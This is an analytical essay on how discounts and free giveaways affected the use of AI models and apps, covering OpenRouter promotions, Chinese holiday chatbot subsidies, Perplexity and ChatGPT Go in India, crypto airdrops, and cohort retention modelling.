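Even if the discount caused nearly all of the increase in Terra's and Luna's use, the whole market may have grown much less than their use did. The two models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. OpenRouter reports that other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, and concludes that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI.

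That is true of shares, but it does not show how many tokens customers moved from one model to another. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one model grows, the others lose share even if nobody stops using them. Take 100 tokens of traffic before the discount, divided as OpenRouter describes, and suppose that all of Terra's and Luna's growth was new use:

| | Tokens before | Tokens during | Change in share |
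|---|---|---|---|
| Terra and Luna | 0.7 | 8.4 | +7.1 points |
| OpenAI's other models | 6.4 | 6.4 | −0.5 points |
| Other companies' models | 92.9 | 92.9 | −6.6 points |

In this example, other companies lose no tokens, but their share falls by 6.6 points, more than the actual drop of 5.3 points. OpenAI's other models actually lost about four times as much share as they do in the example. The share figures are therefore better evidence that Terra and Luna replaced other OpenAI models than that they replaced competitors' models. Some of that replacement would probably have happened at full price, as customers moved to the new generation.

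Token counts show a similar pattern. Most rivals' use rose during the promotion, although Anthropic's did not. The rivals' use might have risen faster without the discount, since OpenRouter's total traffic grew about tenfold between May and November. Some of the new use on OpenRouter may also have come from customers who had been buying Luna directly from OpenAI, since they could halve their bills by switching.

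A randomised offer would have given a much clearer answer. If OpenRouter had given the discount to a random half of its customers, it could have compared the two halves' total use across all models. Customers finding new work for Luna would have raised that total, while customers switching to it from other models would have left the total unchanged. OpenRouter would still have needed to ask customers about their use outside its service.

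One model's response to a discount can be a poor guide to how the whole industry would respond, because some of the added use may come from rivals. Suppose a model halves its price and its use rises from 10 tokens to 25, with 11 of the extra tokens taken from rivals and 4 new. Its revenue rises by 25%. If every company halved its prices, none would gain use from the others, and if each added new use in the same proportion, industry-wide use would rise by 40% and spending would fall by 30%.

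### What happened when the promotion ended

When the promotion ended, the prices of both models doubled, from 40% to 80% of the launch price for Terra and from 10% to 20% for Luna. Their combined use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the promotion. If the elasticities above were right and customers responded as strongly to price increases as to price cuts, Terra's use should have dropped by about 71% and Luna's by about 53%.

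Most customers nevertheless stopped using Terra and Luna after the promotion. Of the more than 100,000 who had used either model during it, about 32% used either at all in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. OpenRouter said in a post on X that total use held up "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers.

An example with 100 customers shows how both results can be true. During the promotion, 99 customers each use 1 million tokens a day and one uses 100 million, for a total of 199 million. Afterwards, 68 of the small customers stop, 14 halve their use and 17 don't change, while the large customer increases to 250 million. Total use rises to 274 million, 1.38 times its previous level, even though more than two-thirds of customers have stopped. The small customers' combined use falls by 76%.

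If a few accounts make up most of the total, their growth may have had nothing to do with the discount; one of them might have launched a popular app that week, for example. OpenRouter could test for this by recalculating the total without its ten largest customers and reporting the change for the median customer.

The customer percentages also have problems. Someone who uses Luna on about one day in nineteen has only a 28% chance of appearing in a six-day follow-up, even if the price makes no difference to them, so the short follow-up exaggerates the drop-off. But OpenRouter also excluded "churned" accounts from the data without defining the term. If these include people who left when the promotion ended, the true share of customers who stayed is below 32%.

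There is also no usable comparison for this period. Sol received a 50% discount on 17 August, and its use jumped immediately, so the only days it was still at full price were 15 and 16 August, a weekend. *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month* (Zheng, 2026) announced the same discount on a competing service run by Vercel, lasting until 18 September. OpenAI then cut Sol's list price on 21 August, so a longer follow-up could not have used Sol as a comparison either.

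The new list price may be temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as "promotional pricing" available until at least 21 November. An analyst who assumed every list price was permanent would have classed the extra use as genuine too early.

Luna kept growing for some time. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) put it at 12.9 trillion tokens in the week to 9 September. By 15 September OpenRouter ranked it first, with 17.4 trillion. Luna's popularity therefore probably did not depend on the extra 50% discount, though it may well have depended on the 80% cut that remained. By November Luna had dropped out of the top ten, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, was handling 7.7 trillion tokens a week. When models are replaced this quickly, a forecaster has to follow customers from one model to the next, because a fall in one model's use may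 only mean that they have upgraded.

### Evidence from many smaller price changes

Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, and they change those prices fairly frequently. Demirer and colleagues use this variation, rather than a single promotion, to estimate how a host's token volume varies with its price. They use 32,539 daily records from OpenRouter, each covering one model at one host, and account for differences in speed and in how much text the host accepts at once.

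| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| The model on that date, and each host's usual volume for it | −1.11 |

The first estimate is too close to zero because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. The last estimate, which Demirer and colleagues prefer, works like difference-in-differences repeated over many price changes. When one host cuts its price, the other hosts of the same model are the comparison group.

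The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than the −1.11 measured for individual hosts, because customers can switch hosts and keep the same model. When one host cuts its price, much of its extra usage is likely to come from other hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, although an elasticity of −1.11 would by itself imply a slight increase. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' decisions.

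The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5, so even for a single host it is unclear from the data whether a price cut raises or lowers revenue.

A student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), reaches a similar result with a different method. It uses 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. The prices of individual models barely changed in that time, so Lisk combined the models into 20 groups by developer and type, such as one company's flagship models. The average elasticity was −0.78, which means that halving a group's price would reduce spending on it by about 14%.

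Lisk could not observe use outside OpenRouter, so the size of the total market had to be assumed. For the −0.78 estimate, Lisk assumed that the total market was twice the use observed on OpenRouter. If it is only one and a half times that use, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and halving the price would raise spending by about 7% rather than lower it.

Lisk's results on switching are more stable. When one group's price changed, other groups of the same kind (open-source or proprietary) responded about 15 times as strongly as groups of the other kind. This suggests that an open-source model might have been a better comparison for Terra than Sol was, because fewer of its customers would have left for a discounted OpenAI model. But open-source models may also follow a different growth trend, so using one to reduce spillover could violate the parallel-trends assumption.

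All of these estimates except the one for Terra are fairly close to −1, the point at which a price cut leaves spending unchanged. A rise in tokens after a price cut is therefore weak evidence that revenue will rise. But these estimates are short-run. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms may need time to decide where to use AI, so years of falling prices could increase use far more than a brief discount. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and use grew enormously, but better models and greater familiarity with AI must explain some of that growth.

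### Grok Code Fast's free launch

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025 and let several coding apps offer it free. Within a week it had gained a huge share of the tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues plotted its use alongside that of five popular models for about 20 days before and after the launch. None of the five departed from its earlier trend, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was perhaps the leading coding model at the time. They conclude that Grok Code Fast enlarged the market, whereas new versions of Claude mostly replaced older ones.

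This evidence is weaker than a difference-in-differences estimate because it has no comparison group. Another event that week, such as a large developer joining OpenRouter, could have caused some of the increase. The evidence also covers only free use, so it can't show how much of the new demand would continue if users had to pay.

The elasticity formula doesn't work when the price is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A new model also has no earlier use to compare with. The best evidence would come from the end of the free period, when developers had to start paying. OpenRouter lists the model at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens.

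The free period ended at different times in different apps, which makes the public figures hard to interpret. Kilo, which makes one of the coding apps, says in *The Free Ride is REALLY Over* that its users had free access for months. A support thread for the code editor Cursor, *Grok-code-fast-1 dissapeared from the list?*, records the end of free use there. The website Aigazine reported that the model's use on OpenRouter reached about 240 billion tokens a day in November 2025, up from a usual range of 120 billion to 180 billion. The increase would be strong evidence of genuine demand if developers were paying by then, but some apps may still have been giving the model away. There was little time for a longer follow-up, since GitHub removed the model from its Copilot coding assistant on 15 May 2026 because the provider was retiring it, according to *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast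 1* (2026).

The uneven ending could have made a good natural experiment. An analyst with records for each app could compare use in apps that had begun charging with use in apps that were still free. Any developers who switched to a free app would make the effect of charging look larger than it was, so the analyst would need to follow the same developers across apps. Neither xAI nor OpenRouter appears to have published such a comparison.

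## What remained after large giveaways ended

Large consumer giveaways leave a better public record than free coding models do, because outside firms estimate how many people use popular apps before, during and after an offer. Four numbers make the cases comparable: the level before the giveaway, the peak, the level afterwards, and the share of the gain that the product kept:

share of gain kept = (after − before) / (peak − before)

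An app that grows from 10 million users to 50 million during a giveaway and then settles at 20 million has kept a quarter of its gain, though some of that growth might have happened anyway.

The Chinese figures in the table come from two sources. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) summarises a Morgan Stanley analysis of data from the app tracker QuestMobile. A Reuters report by Pan and Goh uses data from a rival tracker, AICPB. The Indian figures are estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, and the figures for the blockchain Arbitrum come from *Airdrops* by Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023).

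| Product and measure | Before | Peak | After | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, daily users (AICPB) | Under 10 million | 30 million | 22 million | 60–73% |
| Qwen, weekly users (QuestMobile) | 17 million | 165 million | 127 million | 74% |
| Doubao, daily users (QuestMobile) | 84 million | 144.5 million | Above 84 million | Some |
| Yuanbao, daily users (QuestMobile) | 7 million | 40.5 million | Close to 7 million | Close to none |
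| Ernie, weekly users (QuestMobile) | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 2.5 million | 24% |
| Perplexity in India, monthly users (Sensor Tower) | 2.6 million | 22 million | 14 million | 59% |
| Arbitrum, value of deposits (before = 100) | 100 | Over 150 | Over 150 | Nearly all |

The "after" figures for the four Chinese apps date from February 2026, within about two weeks of each peak, and two of the companies were still handing out rewards at the time.

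### The Lunar New Year campaigns in China

In February 2026, four Chinese technology companies paid people to try their chatbots over the Lunar New Year. Alibaba offered 25-yuan vouchers (about $3.60) for drinks, groceries, film tickets and other purchases made through Qwen. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao, and Baidu gave away 500 million yuan through Ernie. ByteDance ran a cash lottery, gave away robots and drones, and promoted Doubao during state television's New Year's Eve gala. On 14 February the market regulator summoned seven platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition", according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

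Morgan Stanley estimates that the four companies' campaigns cost more than 8 billion yuan (over $1.1 billion). It attributes more than 5 billion yuan of that to Alibaba, mainly by multiplying about 200 million orders by the full value of a voucher. Alibaba had announced a budget of 3 billion yuan, or about 15 yuan per order. If it kept to that budget, the four companies' total was closer to 6 billion yuan.

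Single-day peaks overstate how much the giveaways increased use. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report for the bank Nomura, uses QuestMobile's monthly averages of daily users. Yuanbao averaged 17.2 million daily users in February, up from about 7 million in January but less than half its single-day peak of 40.5 million. Over the same period, Qwen rose from 5.7 million to about 38 million and Doubao from 74.5 million to 95.8 million.

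Those averages also cast doubt on one of the published baselines. Wallstreetcn reports that Qwen had 17 million users before the campaign, both daily and weekly. Daily counts are normally well below weekly ones, so Nomura's daily figure of 5.7 million is more plausible. The table therefore uses the weekly series.

Average daily time per user fell at all three of the larger apps while their audiences grew, by about 15% at Doubao, 32% at Yuanbao and up to 51% at Qwen, where it fell to three minutes in the holiday week. Newcomers who spend less time can lower the average even if existing users are as active as before. If Doubao's original 84 million users had kept spending 10.2 minutes a day while the total rose to 144.5 million and the average fell to 8.7, the newcomers would have spent about 6.6 minutes each. Qwen's drop is too large to dismiss, but ordering a cup of tea takes little time,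 and a short visit that ends in a purchase may be worth more to Alibaba than a long conversation.

Some people came only for the free milk tea. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), ordered one through Qwen and then went back to Doubao. But QuestMobile classed only 27% of Qwen's users on its busiest day as participants in the promotion. The other 54 million or so were still several times Qwen's normal daily audience. They may have come because of the publicity, or tried to get a voucher and failed, so a count of redeemed vouchers would miss much of the campaign's effect.

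Morgan Stanley found that Doubao settled above its earlier level, but this gain is harder to attribute to prizes. ByteDance released a new video generator, Seedance 2.0, on 12 February and a new version of Doubao's main model two days later, just before the gala. Either release, or the prizes, could have caused the gain.

### Two trackers, two different rankings

AICPB puts Qwen's peak at 30 million daily users, the lowest of the three big apps. QuestMobile puts it at 73.5 million, far ahead of Yuanbao. The trackers also disagree about when Qwen peaked. QuestMobile's date is 7 February, the day after the vouchers launched, and AICPB's is nine days later, on Lunar New Year's Eve. For Doubao, they differ most on the starting point. AICPB reports that daily users roughly quadrupled to just over 100 million, which implies about 25 million in early February. That is less than a third of QuestMobile's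 figure for 10 February.

Alibaba has not published a daily user count, but its orders provide a rough check. People placed about 120 million orders through Qwen from 6 to 12 February, or about 17 million a day. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, more than half would have had to order every day, unless many people ordered several times. QuestMobile's estimate of 15 to 20 million participants on each of the first two days fits the orders much better.

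QuestMobile may not be the better tracker for every app. Tencent says Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users, which matches AICPB's estimate, while QuestMobile's estimate is 40.5 million. Company announcements can also differ from both trackers. According to Caixin Global, Baidu said monthly users of its Ernie assistant had quadrupled, but QuestMobile shows the Ernie app's weekly users rising by at most 55%. Baidu may have been counting people who used the assistant inside its search app.

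Estimates for the whole market are closer together. QuestMobile counted 546 million users of AI-native apps (apps built around an AI model) in its third-quarter report, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환…AI 네이티브 앱 이용자 5억4600만명*. Analysys, a third tracker, counted 577 million monthly users of AI apps, as 김 (2026) reports in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. The two estimates differ by only 6%, although the firms may not include the same apps.

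AICPB and QuestMobile also both show Qwen's user count falling least from its peak and Yuanbao's falling most. Forecasters can therefore rely on that ranking more than on either tracker's user count for a single app.

### Qwen after the vouchers

Qwen's retention was strong in February partly because Alibaba was still offering vouchers. It extended them from 23 February to 28 February and then to 3 March, so AICPB's figure of 22 million users on 21 February covers people who could still get a free drink. Morgan Stanley makes the same point about QuestMobile's data. Even with the vouchers available, orders fell from about 17 million a day in the first week to about 7 million a day over the period from then to 23 February.

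The first useful figures after the vouchers ended come from QuestMobile's half-year report. TechNode (2026) gives Qwen 167 million monthly users, behind Doubao with 382 million and ahead of DeepSeek with 130 million. TechNode dates these numbers to May, but *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) dates the accompanying total of 499 million users of AI-native apps to June.

The formula can't combine monthly and weekly user counts directly, but the weekly counts limit how high the monthly count could have been. Qwen averaged 17 million weekly users before the campaign, which would add up to at most 75 million in a month, even if completely different people had used it each week. Its monthly audience therefore at least doubled between January and early summer, and it was still that large two or three months after the last voucher expired.

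Even so, Qwen's monthly user total had probably fallen since February. Qwen had 165 million users in its busiest week that month, so its total for February must have been at least that high and was presumably considerably higher.

The users who stayed with Qwen open it less often than people open its main rivals. In September, the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times and the average DeepSeek user 65.9 times, far more than the average Qwen or Yuanbao user, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). QuestMobile now says competition between Chinese apps has shifted from the number of users to the frequency of use, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

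User counts depend less on a giveaway as time passes. By October, Alibaba's office version of Qwen had 46.7 million monthly users, the most in a category that had grown by 84% since July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Few of those people were using it because of the milk tea giveaway in February.

### Perplexity's free year with Airtel

In July 2025 Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, began offering its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine. Sensor Tower estimates that the app was downloaded about 56 million times. Perplexity's monthly users in India peaked at about two-fifths of that number and later fell to a quarter. Some of the gap will be due to second phones and reinstallations, but many people evidently claimed the offer and hardly used it.

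Perplexity kept 59% of its gain in monthly users, yet its estimated revenue rose by only about 60%. If the revenue figure covers the same market and period, more than five times as many users brought in 1.6 times as much money, and revenue per user fell by about 70%. App trackers generally estimate what people spend through the app stores, so their figures would exclude subscriptions bought on Perplexity's website and anything that Airtel paid for the bundle.

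The 14 million may also include people who were still on the offer. The free year begins when a customer claims it, so Airtel customers' free years end at different times. Some of the decline from 22 million therefore probably came from people who left while the product was still free to them, which suggests that price was not their reason.

American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower, reports that Perplexity's Indian downloads were already growing quickly before the deal, rising 600% in a year to 2.8 million in the second quarter of 2025. If its monthly users had grown at that rate over the following year, they would have risen from 2.6 million to 18 million without any giveaway, more than the 14 million it reached. Growth that fast rarely lasts, so the offer probably did leave Perplexity with more users than it would otherwise have had. But the lasting effect is likely to be well short of the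 11.4 million difference between the before and after figures.

ChatGPT is less useful as a comparison product from November 2025, when OpenAI began its own giveaway and Google's AI Pro plan was also free to customers of the phone company Jio. People leaving Perplexity could then switch to another free subscription. Before that, the two apps' trends were almost parallel, and ChatGPT's Indian downloads had grown 587% over the same year.

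### ChatGPT Go's free year

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month (under $5), with message limits ten times those of the free tier. From 4 November 2025 it offered the plan free for a year. The first free subscriptions ended on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). The plan then renews at the normal price unless the subscriber cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

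Some ChatGPT Go subscribers in India who try to cancel reportedly get another discount. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, describes an offer of 99 rupees a month, 75% below the list price, that can appear after a subscriber gives price as the reason for leaving and names Google's Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI has not said whether the offer is a test, a regional promotion or a deliberate way to keep subscribers.

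There is no public figure for how many people began paying when their free year ended. OpenAI's December total of paying users came four weeks after the first free years expired, but the company did not say how many of those users were Indians whose free year had ended.

The first conversion figures, if OpenAI publishes any, will probably overstate how many people are willing to pay full price. Because subscriptions renew automatically, people who forget to cancel will count as paying customers for at least a month, and people on the 99-rupee offer will also count. A better measure would be the share of free-year users who make a fourth monthly payment. By then, 99-rupee subscribers would be paying full price, and most people who forgot to cancel would have noticed the charge. Nobody can make a fourth payment before February 2027.

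*ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to show ads to free and Go users in India, so the company may still earn something from people who refuse to pay.

### How quickly airdrop recipients sold

Messias and colleagues used blockchain records to follow individual accounts after nine airdrops, up to October 2024. They measured how quickly recipients sent the free crypto tokens to an exchange, where people usually sell them. The last column covers only recipients who sent tokens to an exchange.

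| Airdrop | Recipients | Share of tokens sold in the first transfer | Share of recipients who sent tokens to an exchange | Median days until they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 66% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1inch | 43,806 | 59% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Optimism | 160,603 | 48% | 61% | 0.3 |
| ENS | 102,824 | 47% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Uniswap | 221,087 | 44% | 54% | 0.1 |
| Tornado Cash | 5,474 | 34% | 54% | 2.9 |
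| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 29% | 40% | 5.1 |
| Arkham | 64,724 | 20% | 16% | 0.01 |
| dYdX | 72,870 | 14% | 22% | 0.04 |

Most sellers sold within days, and half of Arkham's sold within about 20 minutes. In eight of the nine airdrops, the typical recipient moved the token only once.

Messias and colleagues read this as a sign that recipients "jump ship", but selling a free token is different from leaving the service that issued it. Someone can sell Uniswap's token and keep trading on Uniswap. Lido's recipients sold the largest share of their tokens but had the longest record of activity, with a median of 43 days between their first and last transfers. Lido had only 516 recipients, which is a weak basis for a general rule, but its case shows that selling a larger share of tokens doesn't have to mean a shorter record of activity.

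### Arbitrum before and after its airdrop

The best evidence about use comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. After its airdrop in March 2023, daily active addresses stayed about 50% above their average for the preceding 50 days, but transactions per address fell to less than 75% of their earlier level. These figures imply that total transactions rose by at most about 12%, so the increase in active addresses overstated the lasting gain in transactions several times over.

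Rival blockchains without an airdrop that spring did at least as well as Arbitrum. Before the airdrop, Arbitrum had 2.6 times as many daily addresses as its competitor Optimism. In the last 50 days of the data, it had 1.83 times as many, which was 30% fewer than if it had grown at Optimism's rate. Its daily transaction fees, which cost more to fake, were 11% lower than they would have been at Optimism's growth rate.

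However, Optimism is a doubtful comparison because it distributes its own tokens in several rounds, so some of its users may have been working towards the next round. It also launched a major upgrade during the period. Messias and colleagues acknowledge that blockchains with no current airdrop attract people who hope for a future one. Arbitrum may therefore have lost users to other rewards, much as Perplexity may have lost users to ChatGPT Go.

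The "before" level has a similar flaw. Arbitrum rewarded only activity before 6 February 2023, but people who did not know the cut-off date would have kept making transactions in the hope of qualifying. Nearly all of the 50-day baseline falls after that date. If much of the baseline activity came from people chasing the airdrop, the real gain over ordinary use was larger than 50%.

Deposits were the exception, rising in value by more than 50% immediately after the airdrop and falling little afterward. Part of that increase could be the new tokens themselves, which recipients could deposit instead of selling. Messias and Yaish did some of this work while employed by Matter Labs, which develops ZKsync, one of the rivals in the comparison.

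*Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed. Recipients often sell what they were given and leave, but some studies show longer-lasting effects on a platform's deposits or market value. One explanation the paper offers is that rewarded users can leave behind things that other people keep using, such as reviews, listings and software connections, so the platform could still benefit after all the rewarded users have left.

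### Paying people to deposit funds

Liquidity mining rewards people for depositing funds in a pool that others trade against. *Gasp* (2026), which describes a new trading system, says that such deposits, known as "mercenary capital", tend to move quickly to whichever pool pays most. Gasp's rewards start very low and rise the longer a deposit stays, so someone who leaves after a few days earns almost nothing. The paper does not measure how much money usually leaves or how soon, so it is better evidence of designers' concerns than of actual retention.

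*Causal Effects of Protocol-Fee Changes on Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2026) compares pools before and after a change in the fee that the trading system itself collects, which is a different event from the end of a reward. It detects no average withdrawal of deposits in the short run, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The interval for active deposits runs from −1.11 to 0.33 on a scale that behaves like a logarithm for large amounts, so the result is compatible with anything from a 67% fall (e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33) to a 39% rise (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39).

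### Why some gains lasted

In the AI cases, the share of the gain that remained ranged from almost none to about three-quarters, so forecasters can't apply a single discount rate to the next giveaway. Yuanbao's cash gifts preserved about as little of the gain as the reputation of crypto airdrops would suggest. This weakens the idea that AI products always retain people better because the products are useful.

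Continuing rewards explain part of the difference. Alibaba was still offering rewards when both trackers measured Qwen's retention, and the 99-rupee offer could similarly affect ChatGPT Go's early figures. But vouchers that expired in March can't directly explain an audience that was at least twice its January size in May or June.

The strongest rival explanation for Perplexity is that its growth would have happened anyway, but this explanation is weaker for Qwen. QuestMobile's total for AI-native apps rose by 85% in the year to June, while Qwen's monthly users rose by at least 120% in about five months. Qwen therefore grew faster than the market even under the least favourable assumption. However, Alibaba had also added agent functions just before the holiday, which might have attracted many of the same people without a subsidy.

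Habit may explain why Qwen outlasted Yuanbao. To use Alibaba's vouchers, people had to buy something through the chatbot, which Alibaba wants them to keep doing after the vouchers end. Yuanbao's users entered 3.6 billion lucky draws, which are useless without prizes. AICPB similarly attributes Qwen's retention to "practical, everyday use cases". George Chen, an analyst at the consultancy the Asia Group, told NPR that a comparable fight between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade ago gave Chinese e-commerce a big boost.

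The amount spent is a less convincing explanation, because Tencent and Alibaba may have paid similar amounts for users who then behaved very differently. Based on Nomura's monthly averages, Tencent spent about 98 yuan for each daily user that Yuanbao added in February. Alibaba spent between 92 and 153 yuan per added user, depending on whether its own budget or Morgan Stanley's estimate is right.

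Product quality must matter too, since DeepSeek has 130 million monthly users and the second-highest frequency of use, yet was not one of the four companies that ran the big holiday campaigns. But none of these cases has a clean control group, and the trackers' totals can't show whether the people who came for a reward were still there months later. Alibaba could have learned much more from extending the vouchers if it had let them expire on 23 February in some randomly chosen cities and on 3 March in the others. The difference in use between the two groups of cities would have shown how much of Qwen's use still depended on the free drinks.

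## Measuring retention by cohort

A company can use its own records to track each cohort separately in a retention table and see whether the people who came for a reward stayed.

### Building a retention table

The analyst first chooses a starting event, which determines who belongs to a cohort. Suppose 1,000 people open an account with a chatbot, 600 of them send at least one message, and 90 are still using it three months later. Retention is 9% if the cohort starts when people open an account, but 15% if it starts with their first message.

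The measurement period should match how often people need the product. The analyst also has to decide how much activity counts as retention. A minimum of one message a month will include people who opened the app by accident, while a minimum of ten days of use a month will exclude occasional users who would miss the product if it were gone.

This table follows four imaginary cohorts. The company ran a promotion in February and tightened its message limits in May.

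| Joined | Sign-ups | Active after 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 45% | 34% |
| February | 4,000 | 30% | 20% | 13% | – |
| March | 1,000 | 60% | 40% | – | – |
| April | 1,000 | 48% | – | – | – |

The February row is low throughout because the promotion attracted people who soon left. The last figure in every row comes from May and is about a fifth lower than it would have been under the old limits. An analyst who saw only the April row might conclude that April's newcomers were less interested in the product.

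The next step is to split each row by how people arrived and whether they paid. Some of February's 4,000 sign-ups would have come without the promotion, and their retention may look like January's.

Free offers can also change what people use a product for. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that programming often made up more than 80% of xAI model use. In late November 2025, the shares for technology, role-play and academic work rose, around the time some consumer apps were offering an xAI model free. The study suggests the offer brought in many people who weren't developers. Retention among the earlier programmers would be a poor guide to how long these newcomers stayed.

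### Restarting the clock when the incentive ends

Retention measured from sign-up can look good simply because the product is still free. Suppose 1,000 people start a three-month free trial, 600 are active on its last day, and 150 of those 600 are still active three months later. The company could truthfully report 60% retention at three months. Measured from the end of the trial, however, three-month retention is only 25%, and the 150 people who stayed are 15% of the original sign-ups.

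The second clock should start on the date each person's offer ends, because a calendar-month total would mix people who are paying with people still on the offer. If the company offers someone another discount when they try to cancel, the clock should restart when that discount ends.

The analyst should leave people out of the three-month column until three months have passed since their incentives ended. Counting them sooner, as either lost or retained, would skew the retention rate.

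### Rising retention without growing loyalty

Retention often improves as a cohort gets older, and companies may take this as a sign that people are growing attached to the product. The same pattern appears when the least interested people leave first.

Suppose a promotion brings in 1,000 sign-ups, 700 for the reward and 300 for the product. Each month, the first group retains 20% of its remaining users and the second retains 90%.

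| | Sign-ups | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came for the reward | 700 | 140 | 28 | 6 |
| Came for the product | 300 | 270 | 243 | 219 |
| Total, before rounding the rows above | 1,000 | 410 | 271 | 224 |
| Share of the previous month's users who stayed | – | 41% | 66% | 83% |

Month-to-month retention doubles, although nobody in either group has become more loyal. By the third month, nearly everyone who came for the reward has left, so the 83% mostly reflects people who came for the product. Applying that rate to the next 1,000 sign-ups would give a forecast of about 570 remaining after three months, instead of 224.

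Combining all cohorts into one retention rate can also mislead, because the rate can rise simply because the company stops gaining users. If the company gained 1,000 such sign-ups every month, it would eventually have 3,875 active users at the start of each month and keep 74% of them. If it then stopped the promotion and nobody new joined, its retention rate would rise to 86% the following month.

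The company can't tell from the totals alone whether people became more loyal or the less loyal ones left. If it recorded who arrived through the reward, it could calculate retention for each group and see that neither rate had changed. That record will be imperfect, because some people who collect a reward would have signed up anyway.

### Projecting retention beyond the data

Real customers do not fall neatly into two groups. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, give a more general model, in which each customer has a fixed chance of leaving in every period, as if tossing a weighted coin. The chance differs between customers and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They call this the shifted-beta-geometric model. It gives the share of the previous period's customers who stay in period t as:

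r(t) = (β + t − 1) / (α + β + t − 1)

Multiplying these rates together gives cohort retention, the share of the original customers who remain:

S(t) = r(1) × r(2) × … × r(t)

The formula makes r(t) rise with time even though no individual's chance of leaving changes. Fader and Hardie tested it on two groups of customers from an unnamed subscription business, using seven years of data to predict the twelfth year. For the regular customers, they estimated α at 0.704 and β at 1.182. The formula then gives retention of 63% in the first year, 76% in the second and 95% in the twelfth. The actual rates were 63%, 74% and 95%.

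After twelve years, 17.3% of the regular customers and 39.4% of the high-end customers remained. The model's predictions were within about 2% and 4% of those figures. Ordinary curves were much less accurate. For the high-end group, a straight line predicted 81% too few remaining customers and a quadratic curve predicted 92% too many, although the quadratic had fitted the first seven years almost perfectly. If the regular customers had kept leaving at their first-year rate, only 0.4% of them would have remained.

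The model also works reasonably well on the promotion example for a while. The first two months' totals of 410 and 271 give α of about 0.80 and β of about 0.55. With those values, the model predicts 74 survivors after one year, compared with 85 in the example, and 43 after two years, compared with 24. The error grows because month-to-month retention in the model keeps rising towards 100%, while retention among the example's most loyal users never exceeds 90%.

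A larger problem for AI forecasts is that when an incentive ends, every user's chance of leaving changes at once. An analyst can't use eleven months of data from a free year to predict how many people will pay in the thirteenth month, however well a curve fits the data. The model should be fitted to what happened after the incentive ended. *Fitting the sBG Model to Multi-Cohort Data* (Fader and Hardie, 2007) covers the use of several cohorts, so a company need not rely on a single group of former trial users.

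Individual customers may also become more or less likely to leave over time. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) account for this with another model, the beta-discrete-Weibull, in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*. But a good fit to past totals doesn't prove that customers have formed a habit, because changes in which customers remain can produce similar curves.

The original model is also designed for contracts, where a company knows when a customer has left. A free chatbot's owner sees only that someone has stopped using it, and that person may come back.

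### Customers won with trials and discounts

Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied 16,512 customers of a large European digital television provider. Of these, 12,612 had started with a three-month free trial and 3,900 had signed a regular contract. By the end of the data, 48% of the trial customers had left, compared with 34% of the regular ones.

Part of this gap comes from the terms of the two offers. Trial customers could leave without a penalty during the first three months, while regular customers who broke their 12-month contract paid €50 plus €6 for each remaining month. To isolate the effect of the trial, Datta and colleagues paired each trial customer with a similar regular one and adjusted for fees, penalties and marketing. The trial customers were still less inclined to stay, even after the trial ended, and their estimated lifetime value to the company was 59% lower on average.

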